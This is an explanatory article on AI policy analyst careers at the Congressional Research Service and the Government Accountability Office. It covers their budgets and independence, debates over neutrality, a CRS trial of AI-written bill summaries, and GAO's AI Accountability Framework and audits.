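# AI policy analyst jobs at the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office

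## Who does research for Congress

The United States Congress has 535 voting members, 100 senators and 435 representatives, who may vote on farm loans, missile defense and medical privacy in a single week. Hardly any of them were experts on artificial intelligence (AI) when they took office, so they depend on staff for research. Each member has a *personal office*, and each committee, a smaller group of members who hold hearings and draft bills in one field, has its own staff. Two *support agencies*, which are nonpartisan and serve all of Congress, also employ researchers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) does research and legal analysis, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs.

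Someone can work on AI policy for Congress in any of the four. The jobs differ in who directs the work, who may request it and who may read it.

### Personal offices and committees

Staff in a personal office work for one senator or representative, who hires them, can dismiss them and is the only person in Congress who can assign them work. The public sees only what the member releases, such as bills, speeches and letters to agencies, and not the staff memos behind them.

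Congress gives each member an allowance for salaries and office costs. For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, these allowances totaled $850.0 million in the House and $645.4 million in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), a report on the yearly bill that funds Congress. That averages a little under $2 million per representative and about $6.5 million per senator.

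A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, hires the majority staff, and the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, hires the minority staff. Both staffs may work on the same AI bill at the same time, one trying to pass it and the other trying to stop it. The public sees more of their work than it does of the work of personal office staff, because most hearings are open and a committee usually publishes a report with any bill it sends to the full chamber. The advice that staff give their chair or ranking member beforehand mostly stays private. House and Senate committees had a combined total of about $461 million in fiscal 2026.

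Members' offices and committees together get roughly twice as much money as CRS and GAO combined, so most of what Congress spends on staff goes to people who work for one party or the other.

### The Congressional Research Service

In 1914 Congress set up a Legislative Reference Service inside the Library of Congress to look things up for members. Members came to want analysis as well as facts, and the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 turned the service into the larger CRS. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* (2026), an issue of a newsletter about Congress, the Act allowed CRS specialists to analyze a proposal, determine whether enacting it was advisable, project its results and present other ways to achieve them. They could also write reports on their own initiative and give confidential guidance to individual offices.

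The Congressional Research Service (CRS) takes requests only from members of Congress, committees and their staff, regardless of party. It describes its analysis as "authoritative, confidential, objective and nonpartisan". CRS writes general reports for all of Congress, which it publishes online under a 2018 law, but its answers to particular offices are confidential. According to First Branch Forecast, in fiscal 2024 CRS produced about 1,000 new reports and 1,700 updated ones, along with 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices and 2,500 confidential memos. A custom response can be a long piece of work or a quick one, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but CRS analysts clearly do a good deal of work that the public never reads.

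CRS works only for Congress, but its director, Karen Donfried, answers to the Librarian of Congress, whom the president nominates and the Senate votes on. In 2026 the acting Librarian was Robert Newlen, who once worked at CRS. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) asked senators for CRS's funding as part of the Library's. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would, among other things, change how the Librarian is chosen.

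Two things protect the analysts' independence. The first is oversight of the Library of Congress by a joint committee of both chambers, which Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service* describes. The second is the law that governs CRS. *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, the Committee on House Administration's summary of its June 2026 hearing, quotes the committee's Republican chair, Bryan Steil, as saying that the law "guarantees complete research independence". People inside CRS have long disputed how bold analysts may be in their writing, and legal independence does not settle that question.

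CRS is small. At that hearing, it said it employs about 596 people and spends 94% of its budget on them, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. Congress gave it $136.1 million for fiscal 2026.

### The Government Accountability Office

Congress created GAO through the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 to check how the executive branch spends public money. GAO is an independent agency within the legislative branch. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve, and only Congress can remove the person from office.

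The president does nominate the head of GAO, but the law requires a bipartisan panel of legislators to recommend at least three candidates first (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, and Democrats complained that Republicans had skipped the panel's deliberations. GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of breaking a 1974 budget law by withholding money that Congress had appropriated, and the White House budget director has called GAO "hyper partisan". A few Republicans also had doubts about the nomination, and a spokesman for Senator John Curtis said the senator was concerned that the choice was too partisan for such a long and independent appointment (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A Senate committee still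 advanced the nomination. As of December 1, another Republican, Thom Tillis, was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees, and the full Senate had yet to decide (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation vote*).

The outcome matters to analysts because the Comptroller General runs the agency that reviews and issues their reports. The 15-year term would protect a partisan Comptroller General from pressure just as much as it protects an independent one.

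Congress assigns work to GAO mainly through mandates and requests. A *mandate* is a legal requirement to carry out a particular study, while a *request* usually comes from a committee's chair or ranking member. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, acting Comptroller General Brown (2026) told senators that mandates and requests together use at least 95% of GAO's resources, and that mandates, which take priority, make up about half of the work under way. GAO starts the small remainder on its own authority. Individual members can also make requests, but GAO ranks requests by priority, and a junior member with no committee post is much more likely to get a prompt answer from CRS. GAO received 538 requests in fiscal 2025, and 90% of Congress's full committees made at least one, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.

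GAO publishes most of its work, except for classified or otherwise sensitive material, and this is where it differs most from CRS. A senator who needs to know by Friday whether a bill's definition of "AI system" would cover a spam filter can ask CRS and get a confidential answer. If a committee wants to know whether federal agencies keep accurate lists of the AI they use, it asks GAO and waits months for a report that the agencies and the press will also read.

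GAO is also more than five times as large as CRS. Its fiscal 2026 budget included $811.9 million in appropriations and paid for the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. But GAO is shrinking, and Brown's request for fiscal 2027 would support 3,210, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The request would raise appropriations by 5.9%, but GAO also has to absorb pay and benefit costs that rose through several years of flat funding. The House committee's bill would instead cut GAO's appropriation by 24.6% and raise CRS's by 2.7%.

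### How Congress lost one technology office and built another

Congress once had a support agency just for science and technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972. OTA pioneered the *technology assessment*, a study of what a technology can do, what effects it may have and how policymakers could respond.

Congress closed OTA more to shrink government than for reasons to do with technology. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising a smaller government, and they began with Congress's own staff. First Branch Forecast reports that the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, cut committee staff spending, GAO's staff, and CRS's staff by more than 20% each, and eliminated OTA. The office closed in 1995, when Congress withdrew its funding for fiscal 1996.

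GAO took on part of the work. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the agency began doing technology assessments in 2002 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008. But GAO was still mainly an auditing agency, and by 2018 members of both parties wanted more assessments, partly because of some embarrassing public exchanges between lawmakers and the heads of technology companies. In documents accompanying the fiscal 2019 funding bill, Congress encouraged GAO to create a more prominent office for science and technology. In response, GAO set up the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team in January 2019.

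House Democrats, who had just won the majority, had a rival plan to bring back OTA. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What to expect from GAO's new science and tech team* (2019), written within days of the launch, compared the two plans. OTA had a proven model but weak support among Republicans. STAA had Republican support and momentum, but it belonged to an agency whose culture had not served its technology work well, and critics thought GAO's earlier assessments fell short of OTA's. GAO's first plan for the team partly addressed that criticism. According to the Benton Institute's *GAO Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team*, the plan promised methods and standards for technology assessments separate from those for audits, and staff who would work mainly on the assessments.

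The best-known study of the problem came out nine months after STAA began, so it cannot have been the reason for it. In October 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on how to run themselves, looked at six kinds of help that Congress needs with science and technology. It judged that CRS already covered quick answers and that GAO covered full technology assessments. It found gaps in the other four:

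- reports that take weeks or months rather than a year or more
- advice from experts as a member's office works through a problem
- introductions to outside specialists
- *horizon scanning*, which means looking for technologies that will matter some years from now

The Academy set out three options: strengthen the existing agencies, create a new one, or strengthen the existing agencies and add an advisory office. It recommended the third, with STAA taking on more of the work.

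STAA grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. GAO wrote in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the four gaps, but it was assessing its own work in a report for the committees that fund it. It had many new products and events to cite, but whether congressional staff find and use them is harder to establish. The Academy had wanted staff to have a single place to look, yet First Branch Forecast was still complaining in 2026 that staffers under time pressure will not search CRS's website, then GAO's, then everyone else's.

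### Three meanings of "nonpartisan"

According to First Branch Forecast, CRS's managers became more cautious after the cuts of the 1990s. Much of the argument about the agency since then has been about what an analyst must do to be *nonpartisan*, a word people use in three different ways.

"Nonpartisan" can mean serving both parties, so that a Republican and a Democrat who ask for the same help get the same help. CRS and GAO both work this way, but personal offices and committee staffs do not. This standard is fairly weak on its own, because a firm that wrote slanted memos for any paying client would meet it as long as it took clients from both parties.

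It can also mean giving balanced evidence. The analyst reports the good evidence for and against a proposal, in the same way no matter who asked. GAO's statement of its values lists "non-partisan" and "balanced" separately, which is sensible because an agency could be one without the other.

Neutrality can also mean reaching no conclusion, so that the analyst only describes the bill and what people say about it. In a 2004 memorandum, CRS told staff to be neutral when they spoke in public, and critics inside the agency took this as an order to "take no positions and reach no conclusions".

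The third meaning does not follow from the first two. Suppose a bill would make AI developers report every "serious incident" to a federal agency within 72 hours. An analyst might write:

> Supporters expect the bill to warn regulators earlier about dangerous failures, while opponents expect it to overload small firms with paperwork. The bill doesn't define "serious incident", so two companies with the same failure could interpret the duty differently without either clearly breaking the law.

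That sentence gives each side's main argument, and an analyst could send it to any office in Congress. It still concludes that the bill is missing a definition. The analyst found this by reading the text, and members of either party can use the finding to repair the bill or attack it. Under a ban on conclusions, the analyst would have to end the sentence before "but" or quote an outside expert on the missing definition.

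Whether earlier warning is worth the paperwork is a harder question, because the answer depends partly on how much a person values each. CRS does not tell members how to vote on that. But its founding law does seem to allow more than description, since a specialist can hardly determine the "advisability" of a proposal without forming a view.

GAO routinely draws conclusions. It made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025, and it calls its work non-partisan and non-ideological. Its auditors can usually make recommendations without choosing between the parties' aims because they start from an aim that a law or policy has already set and tell the agency what to change to meet it. Timothy Persons, one of STAA's first two directors, saw no conflict between being nonpartisan and making recommendations. In *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, a 2020 essay in *Issues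 in Science and Technology*, he described the team in a single sentence as both a nonpartisan resource and a source of "trusted recommendations".

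## The AI analyst at the Congressional Research Service

In October 2024 the Congressional Research Service advertised for an analyst in science and technology policy to cover emerging technology and advanced computing, including AI and other "intelligent systems", the data they use, and the privacy questions they raise. The job was at grade 12 of the federal pay scale, which then paid $99,200 to $128,956 a year in Washington. The scale has risen a little each January since. New employees with no earlier federal service generally start at the bottom step of their grade, so an outsider can expect a salary near the lower figure.

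### Getting hired and moving up

The analyst's main duties are writing studies, background reports and memos, advising members of Congress and their staff in person, and helping run seminars for them. CRS also wanted someone who could weigh support for innovation against possible regulation and pick up new subjects.

CRS marked three requirements as the most critical: knowledge of science and technology policy, the ability to analyze policy issues, and the ability to write about them. Applicants had to show "fully acceptable" experience in these to reach final selection. They also had to be comfortable with quantitative research, but CRS did not ask for programming or experience building AI systems. It asked for more technical skill when it advertised for a social policy analyst, who needed "considerable skill" with data and programming. A policy researcher who had never trained a model would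 probably have been a stronger candidate for the AI job than a machine-learning engineer with no policy writing experience.

The social policy job was open to people with a relevant degree, four years of suitable experience, or a mix of the two. For both jobs, applicants complete a questionnaire and a structured interview, and some also have a phone interview or a review of their written answers. Anyone hired must pass a background check and a one-year probation.

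The law requires CRS to hire without regard to political affiliation, as Mary Mazanec (2023), then its director, told a House subcommittee in *Majority Questions for the Record*. Her written answers also explain that analysts on a career ladder can rise to a higher grade without competing for a new vacancy. They need enough time in their current grade and a record of work at the standard of the next one. They submit a file of that work, a senior manager makes a recommendation, and the director or a delegate decides. Praise and complaints from congressional offices aren't a formal part of an analyst's rating, but supervisors take them into account.

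People tend to stay, and the average employee in 2023 had been at the Library of Congress for about 13 years. Kevin Kosar, who spent more than a decade at CRS as an analyst and research manager, told the newsletter Statecraft that after one successful year an analyst is "effectively tenured for life" unless they badly misbehave. Most of those who left for another job in 2022 had been there three years or less, so people who dislike the work seem to find out early.

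People can also join CRS as lawyers, research librarians or legislative analysts, who summarize bills. In 2023 it ran a paid ten-week summer internship, and its American Law Division had begun to accept applications continuously instead of only when it had a vacancy. CRS has also asked Congress for money to hire five data scientists and AI developers, who would build tools for the analysts.

### What analysts produce

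CRS analysts spend much of their time on work shorter than the long reports CRS is best known for. The fiscal 2022 counts below come from Mazanec and the fiscal 2024 counts from First Branch Forecast.

| Product | What it is | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| In Focus | A two-page public briefing paper | 280 new (2022) |
| Insight | A public note of about 1,000 words | 246 new (2022) |
| Legal Sidebar | The lawyers' version of an Insight | 184 new (2022) |
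| Short report | A public report of 12 pages or fewer | 278 new (2022) |
| Confidential memo | A written answer for one office | 2,500 (2024) |
| In-person consultation | A private briefing or meeting | 1,850 (2024) |
| Phone or email consultation | Private advice, often quick | Over 57,000 (2022) |
| Bill summary | A neutral description of a bill on Congress.gov | 6,500 (2024) |

CRS published 988 new titles in its four short public formats in fiscal 2022. Its yearly total of about 1,000 new reports seems to include these. If so, analysts rarely start a long report from scratch and far more often update old ones.

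AI now takes up a good part of the catalog. In 2021, CRS's overview of the subject was one general report, R46795. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), last updated on November 20, lists 75 products in 12 categories, and the 2021 overview is no longer among them. Only 19 are full reports, while 27 are In Focus papers and 13 are videos. Recent titles cover the executive order on advanced AI, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and whether antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety among AI companies.

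The list also shows that CRS divides AI work by subject. Laurie Harris, who wrote the 2021 overview, is a named author on at least 11 of the products, mostly on AI in general. Kelley Sayler covers military AI, Todd Kuiken covers biology, and Paul Tierno covers finance. Someone who wants to work on AI at CRS therefore doesn't have to wait for a job with AI in the title, because an analyst hired to cover banking or electricity may end up writing almost entirely about AI.

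### From question to answer

A senator's aide might ask on Wednesday whether a bill's definition of "AI system" would cover a spam filter, and want a fully sourced memo by Friday. The aide can make the request by phone, by email, or in person at CRS's offices in the Library of Congress's Madison Building. CRS logs the request and assigns it to an analyst who covers the subject.

This question involves both technology and the wording of a law, so the analyst would probably bring in a lawyer. Kosar told Statecraft that CRS can put together a mixed team on AI and have it in a member's office the same day. He also thought that keeping the lawyers in a separate division made joint answers unnecessarily hard.

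Two days may not be enough for the memo. Karen Donfried, the current director, told the Committee on House Administration that in such cases CRS might call the aide and ask "what is the urgent thing that your boss needs to know?" CRS might then send the aide a short email about the definition. Donfried promises that whatever arrives by the deadline will be accurate, even if it is less than the office asked for.

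Analysts can read the bill and the published research, but they can't demand documents from anyone. If the aide wanted to know which spam filters a federal agency uses, the analyst would have to ask the agency to volunteer the information or persuade a committee to request it. GAO's auditors have much more power to obtain such information. Kosar said the best CRS analysts spend years building trust with the agencies they study.

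A written answer then goes through review. As Kosar described it, the analyst's section head reads the draft first, followed by division managers. Agency-wide reviewers come next, mainly looking for anything that might get CRS into trouble. Copy editors see it last, if there is time. Kosar complained that hardly anyone in this chain was an editor by training. He left around 2015, so details may have changed. Division review of the lawyers' work once took up to several weeks, but by 2023 managers were finishing nearly all of it within 48 business hours, according to Mazanec.

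Because the answer is confidential, the analyst can't turn the memo into a journal article later. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a public reputation, because much of their best work may never be credited to them outside one office.

Some questions are less interesting than the one about the spam filter. Congressional staff often forward questions from voters, and Kosar said these pull experts away from deeper research, though Donfried encourages offices to send them. Analysts have some freedom to choose what they write about, but the work has to matter to Congress, and a busy analyst may get hundreds of requests a year.

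### Choices without a recommendation

Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), report R48555, compares American and foreign approaches and adds what its subtitle calls "Considerations for Congress". The phrase is part of the house style: ten of the 75 titles on the AI list mention "considerations", "issues" or "options" for Congress, and none mentions recommendations.

A newer report, *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders 2026), for example, gives Congress several options. Congress might change existing data privacy laws. Some members may propose that companies label chatbots and disclose their use of AI. Congress "may consider" funding long-term studies of how chatbots affect their users and public health.

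Greene-Sanders words every idea cautiously and doesn't rank them or say which ones Congress should adopt. But the suggestion about studies begins with "Therefore" because it follows from a judgment that much of what is known about these chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves. That judgment is useful to a member who has read a confident claim about chatbots and loneliness, because it shows that the research behind the claim may be thin. Both supporters and opponents of regulation could accept it.

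A CRS analyst in 2026 can publish a conclusion about the facts and suggest an action that would follow from it, as long as the choice stays with Congress.

### Did neutrality become a ban on conclusions?

Critics say that for years analysts could not do even that. They begin with the 2004 memorandum on neutrality, which was about speaking in public, and a series of incidents recounted in First Branch Forecast.

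In 2006 an analyst accurately described his report on whistleblower protections to a journalist, which angered a committee chair. CRS's director reportedly told the analyst to apologize to his manager or lose his job, and he ended up in another part of the Library of Congress. In 2009 CRS fired Morris Davis, a former military commissions prosecutor, after he criticized the Obama administration's policy on detainees in the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report by Thomas Hungerford on the effects of tax proposals because some members of Congress disliked its conclusions.

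These cases don't all support the charge equally well. Davis was giving personal views in a newspaper, and an agency could restrict that while still letting its analysts reach firm conclusions in their reports. The 2006 case is stronger evidence, since the analyst was only repeating what CRS had already written. Only Hungerford's case directly concerns the conclusions in a report, and it supports the charge only in part. CRS gave in to the complaints, but it later reissued the report with softer wording and the same conclusions.

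The better evidence is about routine work. Kosar has said that for a time managers told analysts not to end a report with a section titled "conclusion". In 2019 the president of the CRS employees' union testified that reviewers stopped some analysts from drawing new ideas together and told them "to instead focus only on what others have said." According to the union, authors also made their projects less ambitious before anyone asked them to. Such self-censorship would do more damage than a withdrawn report and would be much harder to count, since nobody can list the reports that analysts decided not to write.

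The union bargains with CRS's managers, and First Branch Forecast campaigns for a bolder CRS, so neither is neutral. But Kosar had been a manager, and his account matches the union's.

CRS's managers have described a more open workplace. Mazanec wrote in 2023 that CRS encourages its staff to attend academic conferences, and to publish privately if this doesn't conflict with their duties. He added that CRS would review an employee's private writing for objectivity on request. That answers the complaint that CRS hides its experts, but not the complaint about reports, because an analyst could publish a bold article privately and still have to take the main finding out of a CRS draft.

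Mazanec left a few months later, after the union called the agency's leadership a "five-alarm fire". Donfried took over in 2024. First Branch Forecast suggests some of the old culture has survived the change, but notes that outsiders have little evidence. I would not call the old policy a ban, since Hungerford's conclusions eventually became public.

 What managers did was make conclusions risky for the person who wrote them, and a cautious analyst may not notice much difference.

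### The dismissal of the Librarian

In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, which posed a different threat to CRS's independence. The White House named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, but the Library's staff continued to treat Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, as the person in charge. *Library Journal* reported, in an article that Currier (2025) reposted, that employees were waiting for guidance from the Library's congressional oversight committees. It also reported doubts about whether the Library would remain a nonpartisan part of the legislative branch.

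The dispute mattered to CRS because the Librarian appoints its director, and because CRS keeps records of confidential requests from members of Congress. Those requests can include questions about how to investigate the administration. If a senior Justice Department official ran the Library, an aide might reasonably doubt that such a request would stay confidential and hesitate to send it, even if nobody ever opened the files.

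In March 2026 Newlen, still acting Librarian, told House appropriators that CRS had continued to provide "trusted, nonpartisan analysis" (Newlen 2026). The feared takeover of CRS had not happened, but an analyst's protection still depends partly on whom the Senate is willing to confirm as Librarian.

### The bill-summary trial

CRS has a large backlog of bill summaries, and it hoped AI could help. By 2023 it was using AI on very repetitive bills, such as those that name post offices. In March 2024 Newlen, then CRS's interim director, said CRS was developing five generative AI models for summaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). He wanted staff to spend more time on analysis, "which is the really hard work".

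Donfried told a House hearing on June 25, 2026 that CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop reported that lawmakers were "stunned" (*CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026). Legis1, a company that sells political news and data, puts the number of summaries at 3,000.

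Neither account names the models. Two years of testing would have started around mid-2024, so some of the models were probably well out of date by the time of the hearing. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how the best models of December 2026 would do. It also doesn't show how serious the failures were. A summary with an invented provision and one with a slightly slanted adjective could both miss the standard, but an editor could fix the second in seconds. A fair comparison would need to include how often a human analyst's first draft passes without changes.

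CRS planned a new 12-month test comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Legis1. CRS is also breaking summarizing into smaller steps. One tool might pick out the bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts know which to summarize first. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for the five new technical staff and for more specialized models that could handle confidential material. The Library also wanted $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

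Donfried expects AI to make CRS's skilled staff "even more important", because Congress will need sources it can trust. As a director asking for more staff, Donfried has an obvious reason to say so. The trial can't show whether the prediction is right, because it tested the work of the legislative analysts who summarize bills, and an AI policy analyst does a different job.

Quick factual answers are the part of the analyst's job most exposed to AI. Kosar noted that people can already get basic history from ChatGPT without calling CRS. It is harder to replace an analyst who phones an aide, realizes the aide has asked the wrong question, and gives confidential advice. First Branch Forecast proposes that analysts direct AI tools and check the results against their own knowledge before sending anything to a congressional office. An analyst hired now may spend less time looking things up and more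 time deciding whether an AI answer is good enough to send to a senator.

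## GAO's technology assessment team and its AI Accountability Framework

GAO's science and technology team, STAA, writes some reports that tell federal agencies exactly what to fix and others that may list a dozen possible policies without endorsing any. An AI analyst at GAO may work on both kinds.

### What the team does

An STAA audit checks how well an agency runs a program and usually ends with recommendations to that agency. A technology assessment describes policy options instead, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The team also writes two-page papers called Science & Tech Spotlights, advises congressional staff, and lends its scientists and engineers to the rest of GAO. GAO gave these totals in March 2025:

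| Work | What it involves | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | A long study, usually with policy options | 32 since 2019 |
| Audit | A review of federal science or technology programs | 67 since 2019 |
| Spotlight | A two-page introduction, typically written in three months | 53 since 2019 |
| Technical consultation | Comments on draft bills, briefings, questions for hearings | Over 90 in 2024 |
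| Help for other GAO teams | Scientific and engineering advice on their reports | 212 reports in 2024 |

The audits made 210 recommendations. Agencies agreed with 194 of them but had carried out only 94, partly because about a third of the audits came out in fiscal 2024 and some fixes take years.

Most audits involve a lot of reading and interviewing, but some involve testing products. For a 2023 report, staff bought 12 prenatal supplements and had a laboratory test them. Eleven contained more or less of at least one nutrient than the label claimed. The job took less than nine months.

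STAA's engineers write guides to estimating the cost and schedule of big projects, and auditors across GAO use the guides. Its Innovation Lab, with 15 staff, builds data tools, one of which helped auditors identify $1.17 trillion in federal awards as "at risk" because of weak financial controls.

Much of the team's informal work is about AI. GAO advised congressional staff on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024, and once commented on a draft AI bill in under 24 hours. These consultations are confidential, according to GAO (2022), so an STAA analyst does some of the quick, private work that CRS is better known for.

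The team had 166 people at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*, a recruitment page, lists policy analysts, data scientists, biologists, aerospace engineers, software developers and communications specialists among the staff. GAO pairs its technical experts with analysts who know how federal programs work, so a policy analyst doesn't need an engineering degree to work on AI there.

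### How GAO built the framework

By 2020, governments and companies had published many sets of principles for responsible AI, but few explained how an outsider could check whether anyone followed them. An auditor might be unable to see how a system worked because the software was too complex or the vendor kept it secret.

In June 2021, GAO published its AI Accountability Framework to give auditors something to check. AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility* quotes Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, as saying that the framework took broad aspirations "down to the practices, procedures and questions level".

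Ariga signed the framework with Timothy Persons, the chief scientist, and Stephen Sanford, who ran strategic planning. They addressed it to Senator Roger Wicker, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee. The acknowledgments credit more than two dozen other people, including an assistant director, Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, and two successive "analysts-in-charge", Sean Manzano and Dennis Mayo. A new analyst would join a team like this one and would be very unlikely to write a major report alone.

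GAO spent 16 months developing the framework. In September 2020 it held a two-day forum with 23 experts from 20 organizations, including auditors, program managers, software developers and civil liberties advocates. Staff also did 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. They labeled something a "key practice" if at least two independent sources described it as important, and then sent the draft to outside experts for review.

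The two-source rule kept out ideas that only one person supported, but it measures only agreement among experts. GAO did not test whether agencies that follow the practices have fewer AI failures.

The framework has 31 practices under four principles:

- Governance (nine practices): the agency sets clear goals for the system, decides who is responsible for it and plans for its risks.
- Data (eight): the agency knows where the data came from and whether they are reliable, representative and secure.
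- Performance (nine): the agency defines measures of success, tests the system against them, looks for bias and arranges human supervision.
- Monitoring (five): the agency keeps checking the system after launch and decides when to expand or retire it.

Monitoring matters because a system can get worse without anyone changing its code. One forum participant said a system trained on traffic patterns from 2019 might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. GAO asks agencies to decide in advance how much of this *drift* they will accept. It also suggests checking some systems more often than others. A tool that detects phishing needs more frequent checks than one that recognizes ordinary objects in photos, because criminals change their tactics.

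### From a question to evidence

Each practice comes with questions and procedures for answering them. The usual order is to collect documents, review them, and then interview people.

In practice 2.2, GAO tells agencies to assess the reliability of the data they used to develop a model. If an agency uses a model to pick out benefit claims that might be fraudulent, GAO would ask, among other things, how well the data represent the people the system serves.

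The auditor first collects the agency's own reliability assessment, records of where the data came from, any corrections, and a sample of the training data. Suppose 20% of claimants live in rural areas but only 5% of the sampled records come from them. The auditor would run a statistical test to see whether chance could explain the gap.

If it couldn't, the auditor would interview the agency's data scientists and program managers. They might explain that the agency trained the model only on online claims, while many rural claimants apply on paper. The auditor would then have a problem, a cause and a likely effect, which is that the model may be less accurate on rural claims.

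The word "may" matters because a gap in the data doesn't prove that the model makes more mistakes about rural claimants. To show that, the auditor would have to compare error rates for rural and urban claims, which falls under a separate practice on bias. The evidence so far would support a recommendation to add paper claims to the data and test the model again, but not a claim that the agency discriminates against farmers.

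### The Homeland Security audit

GAO first used the framework on another agency in a review of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, STAA director Candice Wright told Federal News Network. The department's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them in cybersecurity. When GAO looked into those two, officials said one wasn't AI. The department's process for reviewing the inventory didn't include checking whether each entry was AI.

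That left one tool to audit. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, receives information about online threats from outside partners, and the tool looks for personal information in it to prevent unnecessary sharing. GAO chose 11 of the 31 practices that suited the tool and an early stage of AI adoption. In its February 2024 report, it found that the department had:

- fully met four, including human supervision and technical specifications, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024)
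- partly met five
- not met two, which were documenting the sources of the data and assessing their reliability

The 11 practices mostly concern records and procedures, so a tool could meet only four of them and still be good at spotting names and phone numbers. But nobody outside the agency could be sure that it was.

GAO made eight recommendations, seven to the director of CISA and one to the department's chief technology officer. The department agreed with all of them, and by January 2025 GAO had marked all eight as implemented. CISA now has a monitoring plan, written testing procedures and a document tracing where the data come from.

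The evidence for one of these fixes looks rather thin. GAO had told CISA to assess the reliability of the data it used to improve the tool. It closed the recommendation after CISA produced a report with measures such as the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing. Those measures mainly show how well the tool works rather than how reliable the data is. CISA also said it tests the tool on a representative range of name and number formats, which is closer to what GAO had asked for.

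### Using a 2021 framework in 2026

GAO does not appear to have revised the framework. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), its August plan for its own use of AI, still links to the 2021 edition and lists it among the documents that informed the plan. GAO has suggested that the Department of Veterans Affairs use the framework's practices as it adopts AI.

The section on data is the most dated part of the framework. GAO's main literature search ended in the summer of 2020, before ChatGPT, and the data practices suit an agency that trains its own model or can get the records from whoever did. An agency that buys access to a chatbot may have no way to inspect a sample of the training data. An auditor could still report that the agency doesn't know what data the chatbot was trained on, but would probably learn more by testing it on the agency's own tasks. The practices on goals, human supervision and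 monitoring are much less dated.

GAO has promised to hold itself to the standards it applies to others, but it is still catching up. In 2024 it criticized the Department of Homeland Security for not documenting its data sources, yet in August 2026 it was still planning a framework that would require its own AI projects to document theirs. Individual projects may already keep good records, but GAO gave its work on data and infrastructure the lowest of its three maturity ratings.

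The strategy also affects analysts' daily work by requiring a person to review any AI-generated content before using it in an audit or assessment, ground it in sources others can verify, and disclose it. GAO says AI cannot replace site visits and other evidence staff gather first-hand.

### How a technology assessment differs

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published on November 20, overlaps with the Homeland Security audit. The assessment covers how attackers and defenders everywhere use AI, while the audit covered only one department's inventory and one tool.

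GAO addressed the assessment to "congressional addressees" rather than a named requester. GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative so that several committees can use them, and may have done so here. A full assessment can take a year or more. The most recent attack in this one's summary dates from June 2026, so GAO was still adding evidence during the assessment's last five months.

Staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a meeting of experts over several days. Before GAO publishes any technology assessment, its staff check the facts, and relevant agencies and outside experts review the draft.

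The assessment found that AI makes familiar attacks faster, more precise and easier to carry out on a large scale. In the June case, attackers used AI agents to look for new techniques in security research and to test malicious code against security products. In a February case, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into several devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, so basic precautions might have stopped the attack.

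Defenders also use AI to find flaws in code and search large amounts of network data. But they have no widely accepted way to evaluate how good generative AI is at attack or defense, and the AI tools can give attackers new ways in.

GAO offers 16 policy options, which it calls "a menu of alternatives", under four goals: improving cybersecurity guidance and practice, filling research gaps, governing AI tools throughout their use, and strengthening the workforce. One option is to require a person to authorize any consequential action before an AI security tool takes it. That could stop a faulty tool from shutting down a hospital's network, but it could also slow the defense against a fast automated attack. An analyst working on the assessment has to explain both possibilities and leave the choice to policymakers.

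The options don't bind anyone. GAO's "policymakers" include legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and companies, and none has to reply. A year after the Homeland Security audit, GAO could list what CISA had done about each recommendation. It will be much harder to tell whether *AI and Cybersecurity* changed anything. Someone who likes to see a problem fixed may prefer audits, while someone who wants to work on AI beyond the federal government will find more of that work in assessments.

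### Getting hired

GAO pays analysts by band instead of on the grade scale that CRS uses. Band I is for entry-level staff, Bands IIA and IIB are for more experienced analysts, and Band III is for assistant directors. Each band covers a wide range of salaries, so an analyst can get several raises before needing a promotion.

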